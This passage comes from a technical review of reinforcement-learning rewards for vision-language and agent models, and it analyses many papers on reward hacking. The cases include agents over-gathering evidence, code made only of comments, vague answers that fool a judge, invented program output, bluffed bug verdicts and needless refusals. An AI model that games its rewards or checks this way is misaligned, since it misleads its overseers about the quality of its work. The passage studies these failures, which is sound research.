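where $H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. Suppose the next token is the height of a bar. With the chart, the model is almost certain, so the entropy is close to 0. Without it, eight heights are equally likely, and the entropy is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. The gain is then about 2.1. A step of algebra that follows from the text has a gain near 0.

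The reward is the average gain over the reasoning, limited to between −1 and 1, and it has the same weight as the reward for a correct answer. With Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, it raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 62.9% to 64.9% and made responses 23% shorter. Leaving out text with a low gain raises the average, so the reward can favor shorter responses even though it has no term for length.

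Shorter responses or greater confidence might have explained the improvement, so Luo, Yi and colleagues trained another model, rewarding it for low entropy when given the image, regardless of its entropy without the image. The table covers five benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and format | 69.3% | 1,751 |
| With confidence | 68.2% | 1,441 |
| With visual information gain | 71.4% | 1,297 |

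Rewarding confidence alone shortened responses but lowered accuracy, so the comparison with the missing image matters. The improvement was larger on questions that the untrained model could not answer without the image (2.8 points) than on those it could (1.5 points). This difference is better evidence of improved use of images than a higher benchmark score alone.

The reward still measures dependence on the image, not accuracy. Luo, Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a confident misreading can score as high as a correct reading. The reward can also penalize justified uncertainty. If a label is blurred, the model may be less certain with the image than with the text alone, which makes the gain negative. The researchers treat negative values as estimation errors because extra information cannot increase entropy on average, but a single image can increase it.

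### What a second judge can settle

Most of these rewards rely on a model's judgment, so a rising score may mean only that the trained model has learned to produce what the judge scores highly. Kancheti and colleagues guard against this by training with one judge, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, and evaluating with another, GPT-5.4. If their model had only exploited quirks of the first judge, evaluation with the second would probably have revealed it, as evaluation with a second PRM did for the text model of Agrawal and colleagues. The fall in contradictions to 1.7% is therefore good evidence that the responses really changed.

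But two judges can make the same mistake, especially if they follow the same instructions. The published instructions for judging sentences are unclear about repetition. Under them, a restated true claim counts as correct, but the judge should also skip a sentence that only repeats an earlier observation. In one published example, the trained model's output includes four sentences stating that there are three giraffes. If the judge counts the repeats, the share of correct sentences rises without any added evidence. The model may have learned to repeat itself from its supervised examples, but a second judge with the same instructions could not show whether the reward encouraged the repetition.

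Human labels would help, but there are few of them. Kancheti and colleagues say that they checked the sentence judge against people, but the validation they report compares a different judge, which scores final answers, with GPT-5. Jia and colleagues inspected some of their evaluation judge's verdicts by hand and found two recurring errors. When the answer options appear only in the image, the judge may wrongly report a contradiction between reasoning that describes a shape and an answer that gives a letter. It also makes mistakes when a model revises its conclusion late in the response.

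Even a perfect consistency judge could not show that the reasoning produced the answer, because a model can reach an answer early and then write reasoning that leads to it. To test for this, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes too.

Luo, Yi and colleagues deleted half the sentences from each of their trained model's responses on WeMath and had it answer again from the rest, with the image still available. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 72.4% when they deleted the sentences with the lowest visual gain, many of which contain calculations, but only to 80.8% when they deleted those with the highest. The model could read the values from the image again, and the remaining text may sometimes have included the answer. Once it had written the rest, the model could therefore mostly do without the sentences that earned the most visual reward.

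## Process rewards in long tasks with tools

An agent works on a task over many turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and calls a tool, such as a program that extracts frames from a video, and the result becomes part of its input for the next turn. A rollout is the whole sequence of turns, and an outcome reward arrives only at the end. GRPO applies a single advantage to every turn, so if an agent chooses the right dialogue but then makes the music too loud to hear it, training discourages both decisions. Rollouts with more decisions have more noise to average out. The process reward that Sullivan and Koller found inside GRPO helps little here, because long rollouts soon diverge from one another.

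Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, measured how mixed the turns are in four kinds of video-editing task. A judge model labelled each turn of an untrained agent as positive, neutral or negative. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative turns, the mixing score is

$$m = \frac{2\min(n_+, n_-)}{n_+ + n_-},$$

which is 0 when one kind is absent and 1 when there are equally many of both. The longest task, which took the agent 87 turns on average, scored 0.651. The other three took 15 to 22 turns and scored 0.297 to 0.390.

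### Training a video editor

The tasks come from 49 films and their released trailers, and each covers a short stretch of a trailer.

| Task | What the agent does | What scores the result | Validation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | Picks the right shots from a pool | Exact rules | 14 |
| Narrative Sequencing | Puts shuffled shots in order | Exact rules | 15 |
| Rough Cut | Sets where each shot starts and ends | Rules and a judge model | 26 |
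| Fine Cut | Adds dialogue, music and transitions, then renders the video | A judge model | 26 |

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on 716 tasks from 43 films, with eight rollouts per task. They tested it four times on each of 81 tasks from the other six films. The agent has a shell and eight media tools and can take up to 100 turns. If it delivers no valid file, its outcome reward is 0.

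For the process reward, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gives each turn +1 for new information, a verified correction or real progress on the edit, 0 for routine work, and −1 for an error or persistent repetition. The average of three such verdicts is the turn's score $r_{i,t}$. The method compares it with the scores of the other rollouts at the same turn number and adds the result to the ordinary advantage:

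$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t}-\mathrm{mean}_t}{\mathrm{std}_t}$$

One run kept the weight $\lambda$ at 0.5 throughout. Another kept it at 0.5 through update 20, reduced it to zero by update 30, and used only the outcome reward after that.

| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
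| Outcome only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Fixed process weight | 0.482 | 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Decayed process weight | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

Almost nine tenths of the decayed run's overall lead over outcome-only training comes from Fine Cut. Outcome-only training was slightly better on two of the three shorter tasks and somewhat worse on the third. The fixed weight hurt performance most on Content Selection, where its score was about what an agent would get by selecting every shot in the pool (0.478).

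### How the process reward took over

With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising until the end of training, while the outcome reward fell after update 30. This is reward hacking even in the strict sense, and it resembles the effect of PRM scores on single responses. The test rollouts show that the agent had learned to do something other than finish the task.

| Training | Turns | Tool calls | Images viewed | Cut off unfinished |
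|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.7 | 61.4 | 32.2 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 0.3% |
| Fixed process weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 143.6 | 44.1% |
| Decayed process weight | 56.9 | 99.5 | 129.8 | 6.2% |

The agent kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns or tokens. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the process reward first encouraged useful habits, such as looking at the footage, and then led the agent to overdo them.

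A more specific cause may be that the scoring rules can penalize a rollout for stopping while others are still gathering information. Suppose that at turn 30 seven of eight rollouts inspect another clip and learn something new, earning +1 each, while the eighth stops with a plain closing message and earns 0. The normalized score of the closing turn is −2.47, which lowers its advantage by 1.24 when $\lambda=0.5$. Even if that rollout delivered a good video and earned an outcome advantage of +1, the update would discourage the closing turn. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

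Outcome-only training also increased the number of images the agent viewed per rollout from 32 to 84, although the reward had no term for viewing images. The agent made fewer tool calls than before.

### How far to trust the decayed weight

The decay schedule is steep. Between updates 20 and 30 the weight is

$$\lambda_u = 0.5\left(1-\frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3,$$

so it has fallen to 0.36 by update 21 and 0.06 by update 25. Zhao and colleagues chose this window after seeing the outcome reward fall in the fixed-weight run, and the decayed run starts from that run's checkpoint at update 20. The result therefore shows that a well-timed decay can work, but not that anyone could have picked the time in advance. On a new task, it would be necessary to watch the outcome reward separately and find the turning point again.

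The gain on Fine Cut, from 0.201 to 0.293, is large, but it rests on 26 tasks and one training run per method. Gemini 3.1 Pro assigns the whole Fine Cut score, and it may share preferences with the process judge, which is a different model from the same family. Results are less clear on the tasks with exact rules, where decay gained 0.052 on Narrative Sequencing and lost 0.017 on Content Selection. The fixed-weight run also beat outcome-only training on Fine Cut despite its unfinished rollouts, but this isn't independent confirmation because the two process runs share their first 20 updates.

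Finer feedback was not always better. Zhao and colleagues also trained the model without any reward, by having it match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, token by token, while the copy had extra information. When the copy was given reference answers, the trained model's overall score was 0.277, slightly below the untrained model's. When the copy was given Gemini's suggestion for each turn, the score fell to 0.044. These runs used one rollout per task instead of eight, so the comparison is uneven.

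### Thought collapse

In an earlier experiment, outcome rewards failed almost completely. In *GTR*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter VLM to play a card game. The agent sees four cards and must build a formula equal to 24, adding one number or operator per turn. It earns 10 for a correct formula and −1 for an illegal move or a wrong formula. The reward depends only on its actions, not on the reasoning it writes before each one.

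During training with proximal policy optimization, the agent's reasoning lost its variety. Regardless of the cards, it wrote that it should append a 10, and then did so. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse. It also happened with a 13-billion-parameter model and with twice as many training steps.

Their remedy, guided thought reinforcement (GTR), corrects the agent's reasoning instead of scoring it. At every turn, GPT-4o checks the reasoning and rewrites it where it is wrong, with help from a program that finds valid formulas. The agent learns to imitate the corrected reasoning, while reinforcement learning continues to train its actions.

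| Training | Success | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised start | 3.0% | −15.30 |
| Outcome rewards | 2.5% | −12.95 |
| Imitating corrected reasoning only | 11.0% | −2.88 |
| GTR (both) | 17.5% | −2.17 |

Imitation alone accounts for more than half of the improvement, which means that much of the gain comes from a teacher with access to solutions. But the agent also outperformed that teacher, GPT-4o with the same program, which solved only 13.5% of games. When Wei and colleagues had a VLM score the reasoning instead of rewriting it, returns rose but the success rate did not. An agent that wins 3% of its games can raise its return by making fewer illegal moves, and a score gives it no corrected reasoning to learn from.

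Thought collapse rarely occurs in simpler card games, which usually take no more than five turns, and the GTR paper says that outcome rewards suffice for them. But outcome rewards don't always perform well on these games. On one, they raised success from 39.0% to 48.0%, while GTR reached 94.5%.

Fading out the guidance had the opposite effect from the one in the video-editing experiment. When Wei and colleagues gradually reduced the weight of imitation, the agent never made the same breakthrough, and its reasoning risked collapsing again. The results probably differed because the card player almost never won, so it had little to learn from without the corrections. The video editor already produced usable work, and its graded outcome reward could distinguish a poor edit from a slightly better one. Corrected text is also harder to exploit than a score, because the agent has to reproduce it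 and cannot get more reward by doing extra work.

### Rewards and penalties for using tools

A simpler kind of process reward adds or subtracts reward when the agent calls a tool, without judging the call. The right amount is hard to set, even in a task of at most two turns. In *VisionThink*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a seven-billion-parameter VLM each image at reduced resolution, with a quarter of the usual visual tokens, and let it request the full-resolution version. The model learned to request it every time when there was no penalty for requests, but never to request it when right answers that used the full image carried a penalty of 0.1.

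Yang and colleagues blame lucky guesses from blurry images for the model's ceasing to request the full image, but GRPO's normalization probably contributed. The untrained model always answered half of the training questions correctly at both resolutions. If eight of sixteen rollouts on such a question request the full image and all sixteen are right, the rewards differ only by the 0.1 penalty for requesting, and normalization turns this into advantages of −1 for requesting and +1 for answering directly. On the other half of the questions, the full image helped a great deal. If seven of the eight requesting rollouts are right but only one of the eight direct answers is, the average advantage is +0.73 for requesting and −0.73 for answering directly. The penalty therefore outweighs the benefit of seeing the full image until the model can tell the two kinds of question apart. As with tool calls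 in FrameThinker, a model that has stopped requesting cannot learn to start again.

Their solution makes the penalty depend on the group. Let $C_{\text{direct}}$ and $C_{\text{high}}$ be the numbers of right answers without and with the full image, and

$$r = \frac{C_{\text{direct}}}{C_{\text{direct}}+C_{\text{high}}}.$$

The rule subtracts 0.1 from the reward for direct answers if $r$ is below 0.2, and from the reward for requests otherwise. It compares counts of correct answers rather than success rates. If 3 of 15 direct answers are right and the only request also leads to a right answer, $r$ is 0.75, so the rule penalizes the request. Across nine benchmarks, the final model matched the untrained model's average score with about half the visual tokens. It was less accurate than a model trained similarly at full resolution, scoring 67.5 rather than 71.2 on MathVista.

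Agents that write code to crop or rotate an image have found similar loopholes:

- In *S1-VL* (2026), the tool score gave full marks to a response with no tool calls, and the model stopped using tools. The revised score gives nothing for zero calls, full marks for one and less for each further call, with a bonus for making any call at all.
- In *DeepEyesV2* (2025), a model without a tool bonus gave up on code after its early attempts failed to run. With a bonus it wrote working code at first, then settled on exactly one block per question, usually containing only placeholder comments.
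- *CodeDance* (2025) reports the same trick, code made up entirely of comments, when every successful tool call earned a reward.

The revised S1-VL score stopped the model from avoiding tools, but it is highest for a single call, which the DeepEyesV2 model learned to fake. Giving the bonus only when the answer is correct is safer. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) does this for optional tools, though it still reports reward hacking during training. A correct answer also doesn't show that the tool helped. In one *CodeV* (2025) example, the agent crops the wrong part of the image, misdescribes it and still answers correctly.

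*TACO* (2026) scores each tool call by how much it helped or hurt the answer, and applies that score to the tokens that made the call. It also cites an analysis which found that training models to crop and zoom raises accuracy mostly by improving the model itself, not through the tool. If so, rising accuracy in a tool-use experiment is weak evidence that the tool reward worked.

### Milestones on the way to the goal

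*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) rewards progress instead of activity. The agents operate Android apps from screenshots in up to 20 steps. When a rollout succeeds, GPT-4o turns it into an ordered list of milestones, such as clicking the search button, and updates the list if the agent later finds a better route. A small text encoder compares the description of each new action with the next milestone, which counts as reached if the similarity exceeds 0.75.

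In a successful rollout, only the steps that reach a milestone get extra reward. In a failed rollout, every step gets a reward equal to the fraction of milestones the rollout reached, so a rollout that nearly succeeds scores higher than one that fails early. The table gives success rates for the seven-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | AndroidWorld | MobileMiniWob++ |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.8% | 57.6% |
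| Outcome only | 39.7% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4o scores each step | 36.2% | 58.8% |
| Milestones | 44.0% | 61.1% |

On AndroidWorld's 116 tasks, the model trained with milestones solved five more than the model trained on outcomes only. Zheng and colleagues emphasize the hard tasks, on which the milestone model scored 19.0%, the outcome-only model 9.5% and the untrained model 14.3%. These percentages fit 21 hard tasks, of which the models would have solved four, two and three. The breakdown by difficulty also implies an overall score of 36.2% for the outcome-only model, but the score in the main results is 39.7%. The small counts and this mismatch make the breakdown weak evidence about long tasks in particular.

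The weight of the milestone reward decays here too, by 1% per epoch, but removing the decay did no harm. Each milestone counts only once and only in order, so the agent cannot keep collecting reward by repeating it, as the video editor could by inspecting more footage. However, the reward is based on descriptions of actions, not the state of the phone, and its matches agreed with human labels on 81% of a test set. Milestones also cannot be listed until the agent has succeeded at least once, so the reward is no use for tasks it has never solved.

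### More rollouts instead of more rewards

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that outcome-only training looks inadequate for long tasks because researchers sample too few rollouts. Their agents use text and code, without images. On a task that an agent solves 5% of the time, only 34% of groups of eight rollouts produce an update, compared with 81% of groups of 32. For a small success rate $p$, the group size needed to get a useful group with probability $\tau$ is about

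$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

With $\tau=0.8$, this gives 32 rollouts for a success rate of 5%, but 160 for 1%.

Researchers trained Qwen3-14B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps that the agent operates by writing Python. A rollout earned a reward of 1 if the final state passed every test and 0 otherwise. Success on new tasks rose from 32.4% before training to 83.2% after, with the same limits on turns and text in both evaluations. The researchers then retrained the model several times, changing one setting at a time.

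| Change | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Two updates per batch instead of one | 17.4 |
| 8 rollouts per task instead of 32 | 16.4 |
| No penalty for drifting from the original model | 7.0 |
| Hardest tasks left out | 6.0 |
| Loss averaged within each rollout first | 5.4 |
| Partial credit for each test passed | 1.8 |

The results show that an outcome reward can teach an agent to work through dozens of turns, and that ordinary training settings can matter far more than a denser reward. They provide less evidence about process rewards because none of these runs scored individual turns. Even partial credit for tests passed depends only on the final state. Pu and colleagues acknowledge that the run with eight rollouts also had a quarter of the training data per update. Each variant had only one run.

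In a second experiment, on repairing real software, they did adjust the reward. A rollout that ended without a usable patch earned −0.2, while a wrong patch earned 0. This is still an outcome reward, but it penalizes the failure that the fixed process weight caused in the video editor. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, scored both unfinished and worthless work 0.

The two main experiments also differ in scale, with Pu and colleagues sampling 2,880 rollouts per update and the video-editing runs sampling 128. Larger groups might therefore have narrowed the gap on Fine Cut. Fine Cut's graded scores seldom tie, but more rollouts would still help separate good turns from the bad ones around them. Testing this would require an outcome-only run on Fine Cut with the compute that the process run used for longer rollouts and three judge verdicts per turn.

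## When the reward check is wrong

Even an exact, rule-based check can reward bad outputs. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found this in *VLM-R1* when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to detect objects. The prompt listed several objects, including one to three that were not in the image, and the model wrote a labelled box for each object it found. The reward was mean average precision, a standard detection score that falls when the model misses true boxes or adds wrong ones.

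The usual scoring program skips any object that has no true box in the image. Drawing a box around a nonexistent umbrella therefore isn't penalized, but missing a real one lowers the score, so the safest strategy is to draw boxes for everything on the list. During training, responses grew much longer and filled up with false and duplicate boxes.

Shen and colleagues fixed this by multiplying the score by

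$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\text{number of true boxes}}{\text{number of predicted boxes}}\right).$$

Suppose an image contains one dog and one bicycle. A response that draws a perfect box around each, plus six boxes around objects that aren't in the image, scores 1 under the original reward and 0.25 with the new factor.

| Training | COCO score | COCO precision | COCO recall | OVDEval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
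| Untrained | 14.2 | 56.1 | 33.8 | 25.5 |
| Original reward | 11.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| With the length factor | 21.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 31.0 |

Training with the original reward made the detector worse. The COCO test exposes the problem because it pools all the images, so every object has a true box in at least one of them and false boxes count again. The length factor penalizes extra boxes but not missing ones. With a 32-billion-parameter model, precision rose from 57.3 to 74.0, but recall rose only from 47.6 to 48.7. The box reward of Kancheti and colleagues penalizes both extra and missing boxes.

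### One weak check among many

A bad check can also damage skills that it doesn't score. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* describes a run in which the GLM-V team had carefully tuned the check for science and mathematics, but not the checks for miscellaneous questions about single images and about several images. On the single-image questions, the reward rose but accuracy did not. On the multi-image questions, the model repeatedly found shortcuts that fooled the verifier. After step 150, the science reward stopped growing and the overall benchmark average declined. Scores on MMMU, MathVista and AI2D, which test science and mathematics, fell sharply even though the check for those subjects was sound.

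The team blames the multi-image check for the collapse. This is plausible because all the domains train the same weights, and GRPO gives advantages as large to a hacked question as to a sound one. But two checks were weak in the same run, so we can't tell from it which of them caused the collapse.

Language-model judges caused a different problem in the team's pilot experiments. After more than 500 training iterations, the model gave some answers that were compatible with the right value but didn't commit to any value. It answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10", which the judge accepted, and a question about relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light".

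The team now recommends unit tests for every verifier, built from outputs typical of its domain. These tests need regular updates, since responses collected before training won't include a trick that appears after 500 iterations.

### The formal definition

Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger gave a formal definition of a hackable reward in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Let $J(\pi)$ be the average true reward of a policy $\pi$, and $\tilde J(\pi)$ its average proxy reward. The proxy is hackable if the set of possible policies contains two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, for which

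$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi') < J(\pi).$$

If the COCO score stands for the true objective, the object detector before and after training with the original reward is such a pair.

The definition requires only that the pair of policies exists, while the stricter definition that Wang and colleagues use also requires that training moves the model from one policy to the other. Skalse and colleagues also proved that if all stochastic policies are possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards treats all policies as equal. By this standard, an answer check is hackable if its designers also care about sound reasoning. The definition therefore can't separate dangerous rewards from usable ones. Whether a reward is dangerous depends on which errors a model finds during training.

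### Hacking rates from 2 to 32 billion parameters

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in Qwen3-VL models of four sizes. Each training example is an image with a request, and the model should answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. After supervised training on 2,439 examples, the models trained with GRPO on 649 requests, with eight rollouts for each. The experiment compared three rewards:

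- The "outcome-only" reward looks for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". On a risky request, a refusal earns 3 and an answer −3. On a harmless one, an answer earns 1.5 and a refusal −1.5.
- The answer-aware reward gives less weight to refusing or answering and adds $3\sqrt{c}$, where $c$ is the share of the words in a reference response that also appear in the model's response.
- The evidence-aware reward also pays for naming things on a prepared list of what the image shows, about 19 items per image. It deducts points for content words found in neither the list nor the reference.

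All three deduct 0.01 per word and penalize heavy repetition.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged the responses to 320 test requests. The table gives the reward hacking rate, which is the percentage of responses that this model labeled as hacking. Hacking includes needless refusals, stock refusal phrases and generic answers that ignore the request, but not proper refusals of risky requests.

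| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Larger models hacked less under every reward, but under the outcome-only reward, nearly all of the decline had occurred by 8 billion parameters. With the last increase in model size, the rate fell from 19.1% to 18.3%, a difference of two or three requests.

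The judge also scored each response from 0 to 10 alongside the supervised model's response. With the outcome-only reward, reinforcement learning lowered the average score by 0.98 points at 2 billion parameters and by 0.64 at 32 billion, where 54.9% of responses got worse. With the answer-aware reward, the average score rose at every model size, by 0.01 to 0.48 points, but 26.4% of the largest model's responses still got worse.

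To find out whether training caused the hacking, Yao and colleagues define a newly rewarded failure rate:

$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacking}\ \big|\ r(\text{trained}) > r(\text{supervised})\big).$$

The newly rewarded failure rate is the hacking rate among only those requests where the trained model's response earns more reward than the supervised model's. For example, if 40 of 100 responses are hacking, and 30 of those 40 are among the 60 requests where the reward rose, the overall rate is 40% but the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%. The reward gains then fall disproportionately on bad responses. The newly rewarded failure rate exceeded the overall rate in several runs, including those at 2 and 32 billion parameters with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward.

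They conclude that training creates failures, but this measure alone can't establish that, because the supervised response may have been a failure too. If both models refuse a harmless request and the trained one does so in fewer words, its reward rises and the measure counts an old failure as newly rewarded. The side-by-side scores are better evidence because they compare the quality of the two responses directly.

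### What these rates say about outcome rewards

The "outcome-only" reward depends only on whether the model refuses, whatever its answer says, so the results are not evidence against answer checks. The reward also favors refusal, because the wrong choice lowers it by 6 points on a risky request and only 3 on a harmless one. A model that can't tell which kind of request it has been given gets a higher average reward by refusing whenever the chance of risk is above one third.

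GRPO's normalization weakens that incentive by making both gaps count equally, but it strengthens the length penalty. If all eight rollouts answer a harmless request, their rewards usually differ only in the length penalty, which then determines the whole update. Some of the measured hacking may therefore be a drift towards short, generic answers. Yao and colleagues did not test this. They attribute the problem mainly to excessive refusal.

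Hacking was more common when both the training and test sets included ambiguous requests. With the two-billion-parameter model, it rose from 42.6% to 48.1% under the outcome-only reward and from 25.5% to 30.6% under the answer-aware one. The outcome-only result follows partly from the reward's design, which gives 2 points for refusing an ambiguous request and 0.5 for answering it, even though the reference response answers it and adds a short safety note.

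The evidence-aware reward did 2.2 to 3.4 points worse than the answer-aware one at all four sizes. Each gap is only 7 to 11 requests, so no single one means much, but they are all in the same direction. A model can collect the evidence points by naming objects without using them to answer.

In an experiment on chart questions, a judge model with access to the image replaced the keyword check, and adding visual evidence to the reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps when the verifier is reliable. The conclusion is reasonable, but the two experiments differ in task as well as verifier. Qwen3-VL-235B was also both the training judge and the evaluator for charts, so the trained model may simply have learned to score well with that judge. A cleaner test would compare both verifiers on the same task, with an evaluator that was not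 used in training.

In another chart experiment, the model was rewarded only for the format of its responses. The reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew 1.1-fold, and the judged quality of the responses fell. The first ratio depends on how low the reward started, but the fall in quality as the reward rose is a clear warning that the reward did not track quality.

### Does the algorithm matter?

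Yao and colleagues also compared three algorithms with a deliberately absurd reward. One exact refusal sentence earned 5 points, near matches earned 1, and everything else earned −1, with a further deduction for long responses. GRPO had hacking rates of 48–53% across models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, had rates of 67–68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 45.5% at 8 billion.

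GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of the difference. If one rollout in eight contains the exact sentence and the other seven earn −1, that rollout's advantage is 6 with RLOO but 2.65 with GRPO.

Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when the reward may be unreliable. But this reward is given only for the refusal sentence, so an algorithm looks robust here if it is slow to learn to produce that sentence. At 2 billion parameters, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest. That slowness would be a disadvantage if the reward were correct.

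### Delay, plateau or collapse

Some verifier errors only slow learning down. If a check rewards right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with a lower probability $b$, and the errors are otherwise random, a right answer still earns $a-b$ more on average. If an otherwise perfect check rejects half of all right answers at random, the difference halves, but right answers still earn more.

Errors that follow a pattern are different because a model can learn the pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in an otherwise exact check. They trained two text models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With the exact check, accuracy rose from about 20% to 90%.

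| Error in the check | Result |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | Delay |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapse |

When the check wrongly rejects some right answers, the model can avoid whatever triggers the rejection and keep learning. For example, when the check rejected answers in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept writing in English but inserted repeated words that confused the language detector. If the model cannot avoid the trigger, as when the check rejects every answer in one subject, it learns nothing from the affected questions.

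Wrongly accepted answers are more dangerous than wrongly rejected ones. When the check accepted near misses, almost every rollout earned the full reward by about step 50, so the advantages vanished, and accuracy stopped rising. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024), a study of rewards from vision-language models, also found that false acceptances hurt trained agents more than false rejections.

"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because they came with different habits. A model that opens with "Certainly" can still do the arithmetic. A model rewarded for "python" wrote code that it couldn't run and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues capture this with a conditional advantage,

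$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t} A_i^{*},$$

where $S_t$ is the set of rollouts that contain the trigger $t$, and $A_i^{*}$ is the advantage that rollout $i$ would get from an exact check. Suppose half of a group is right, so the true advantages are +1 and −1. If three rollouts contain the trigger and one of them is right, $C(t)$ is −1/3.

In a series of runs with three-word phrases as triggers, common phrases led to collapse when $C(t)$ was negative and to a plateau when it was positive. Rare phrases with a positive $C(t)$ could spread along with the correct reasoning they accompanied, while those with a negative $C(t)$ tended to die out. This last result may not hold in longer runs. The arithmetic runs stopped at 500 steps, and the GLM-V model's evasive answer to the counting question, which was presumably rare at first and never right, took hold after more than 500 iterations.

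The check's overall error rate is a poor guide to how well training will go. When the check accepted near misses only above or only below the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted both. But training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed the model's answers in one direction.

### Occasional exact checks

If running an exact check at every step takes too many resources, running it occasionally may be enough. Egashira and colleagues alternated between the flawed check and an exact one. In the runs that had plateaued, an exact check on every tenth step restored most of the lost learning. In the run that had collapsed, the same schedule only slowed the decline, but an exact check on every second step prevented the collapse.

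In most cases the model kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed check then accepted every answer, so training steps that used it produced no updates, and the model learned only from steps that used the exact check. This is encouraging for tasks where people can verify a small share of the answers. However, the evidence comes from text arithmetic with planted errors, and a real judge may have several flaws that interact.

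### Verdicts that cannot be checked

Sometimes one of the possible answers can never fail the check. A model that calls a program buggy can prove it with an input on which the program fails, but no test can prove that a program is correct. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that pay $b$ for the uncheckable verdict and $r$ for a verdict backed by valid proof. If the model's proofs are valid with probability $p$, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns $pr$ on average and a bluff earns $b$. Honesty should therefore survive when

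$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1.$$

One of their code models starts with $p=0.735$. If $b$ is 1, a payment of 1.2 for a valid proof gives a ratio of 0.88 and favors bluffing, while a payment of 1.5 gives 1.10 and favors honesty. Across seven conditions in logic, code and school mathematics, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. (These runs used GRPO without division by the standard deviation, which shifts the threshold.)

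Some runs slightly below the threshold of 1 also recovered, because the model's proofs improved before bluffing took over. To confirm this, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the check with random rewards for honest verdicts, matching the average reward the check gave at the start. Every run below the threshold then collapsed, because better proofs no longer earned more reward and so couldn't restore honest verdicts.

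Raising the reward for proof also has a limit. At a ratio of 3, the two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy. For a ratio below 1, training worked better when the reward for proof started high and was cut once the model's proofs had improved. On the harder logic task, the model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest, compared with at most 47% when the reward was low from the start.

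### When partial credit gets in the way

A reward can also be wrong in a way that helps. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, explain how with a simplified model that has one prompt and a fixed list of possible outputs. Training raises the score $z_y$ that determines the probability of output $y$ at the rate

$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the average reward. A likely output with a decent reward can therefore gain on a rare output with the best one.

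For example, suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. The score of the best output grows at a rate of 0.016 and that of the mediocre one at 0.284, more than 17 times as fast. Once the mediocre output dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best output has become so rare that training makes little progress. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output starts out rare enough. Mistakenly giving the mediocre output a reward of −1 prevents this delay.

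Other errors make little difference, such as a wrong reward for an output the model almost never produces, or a wrong reward that is still below average. The trap is also weaker when the mediocre output resembles the best one, because learning one helps the model learn the other.

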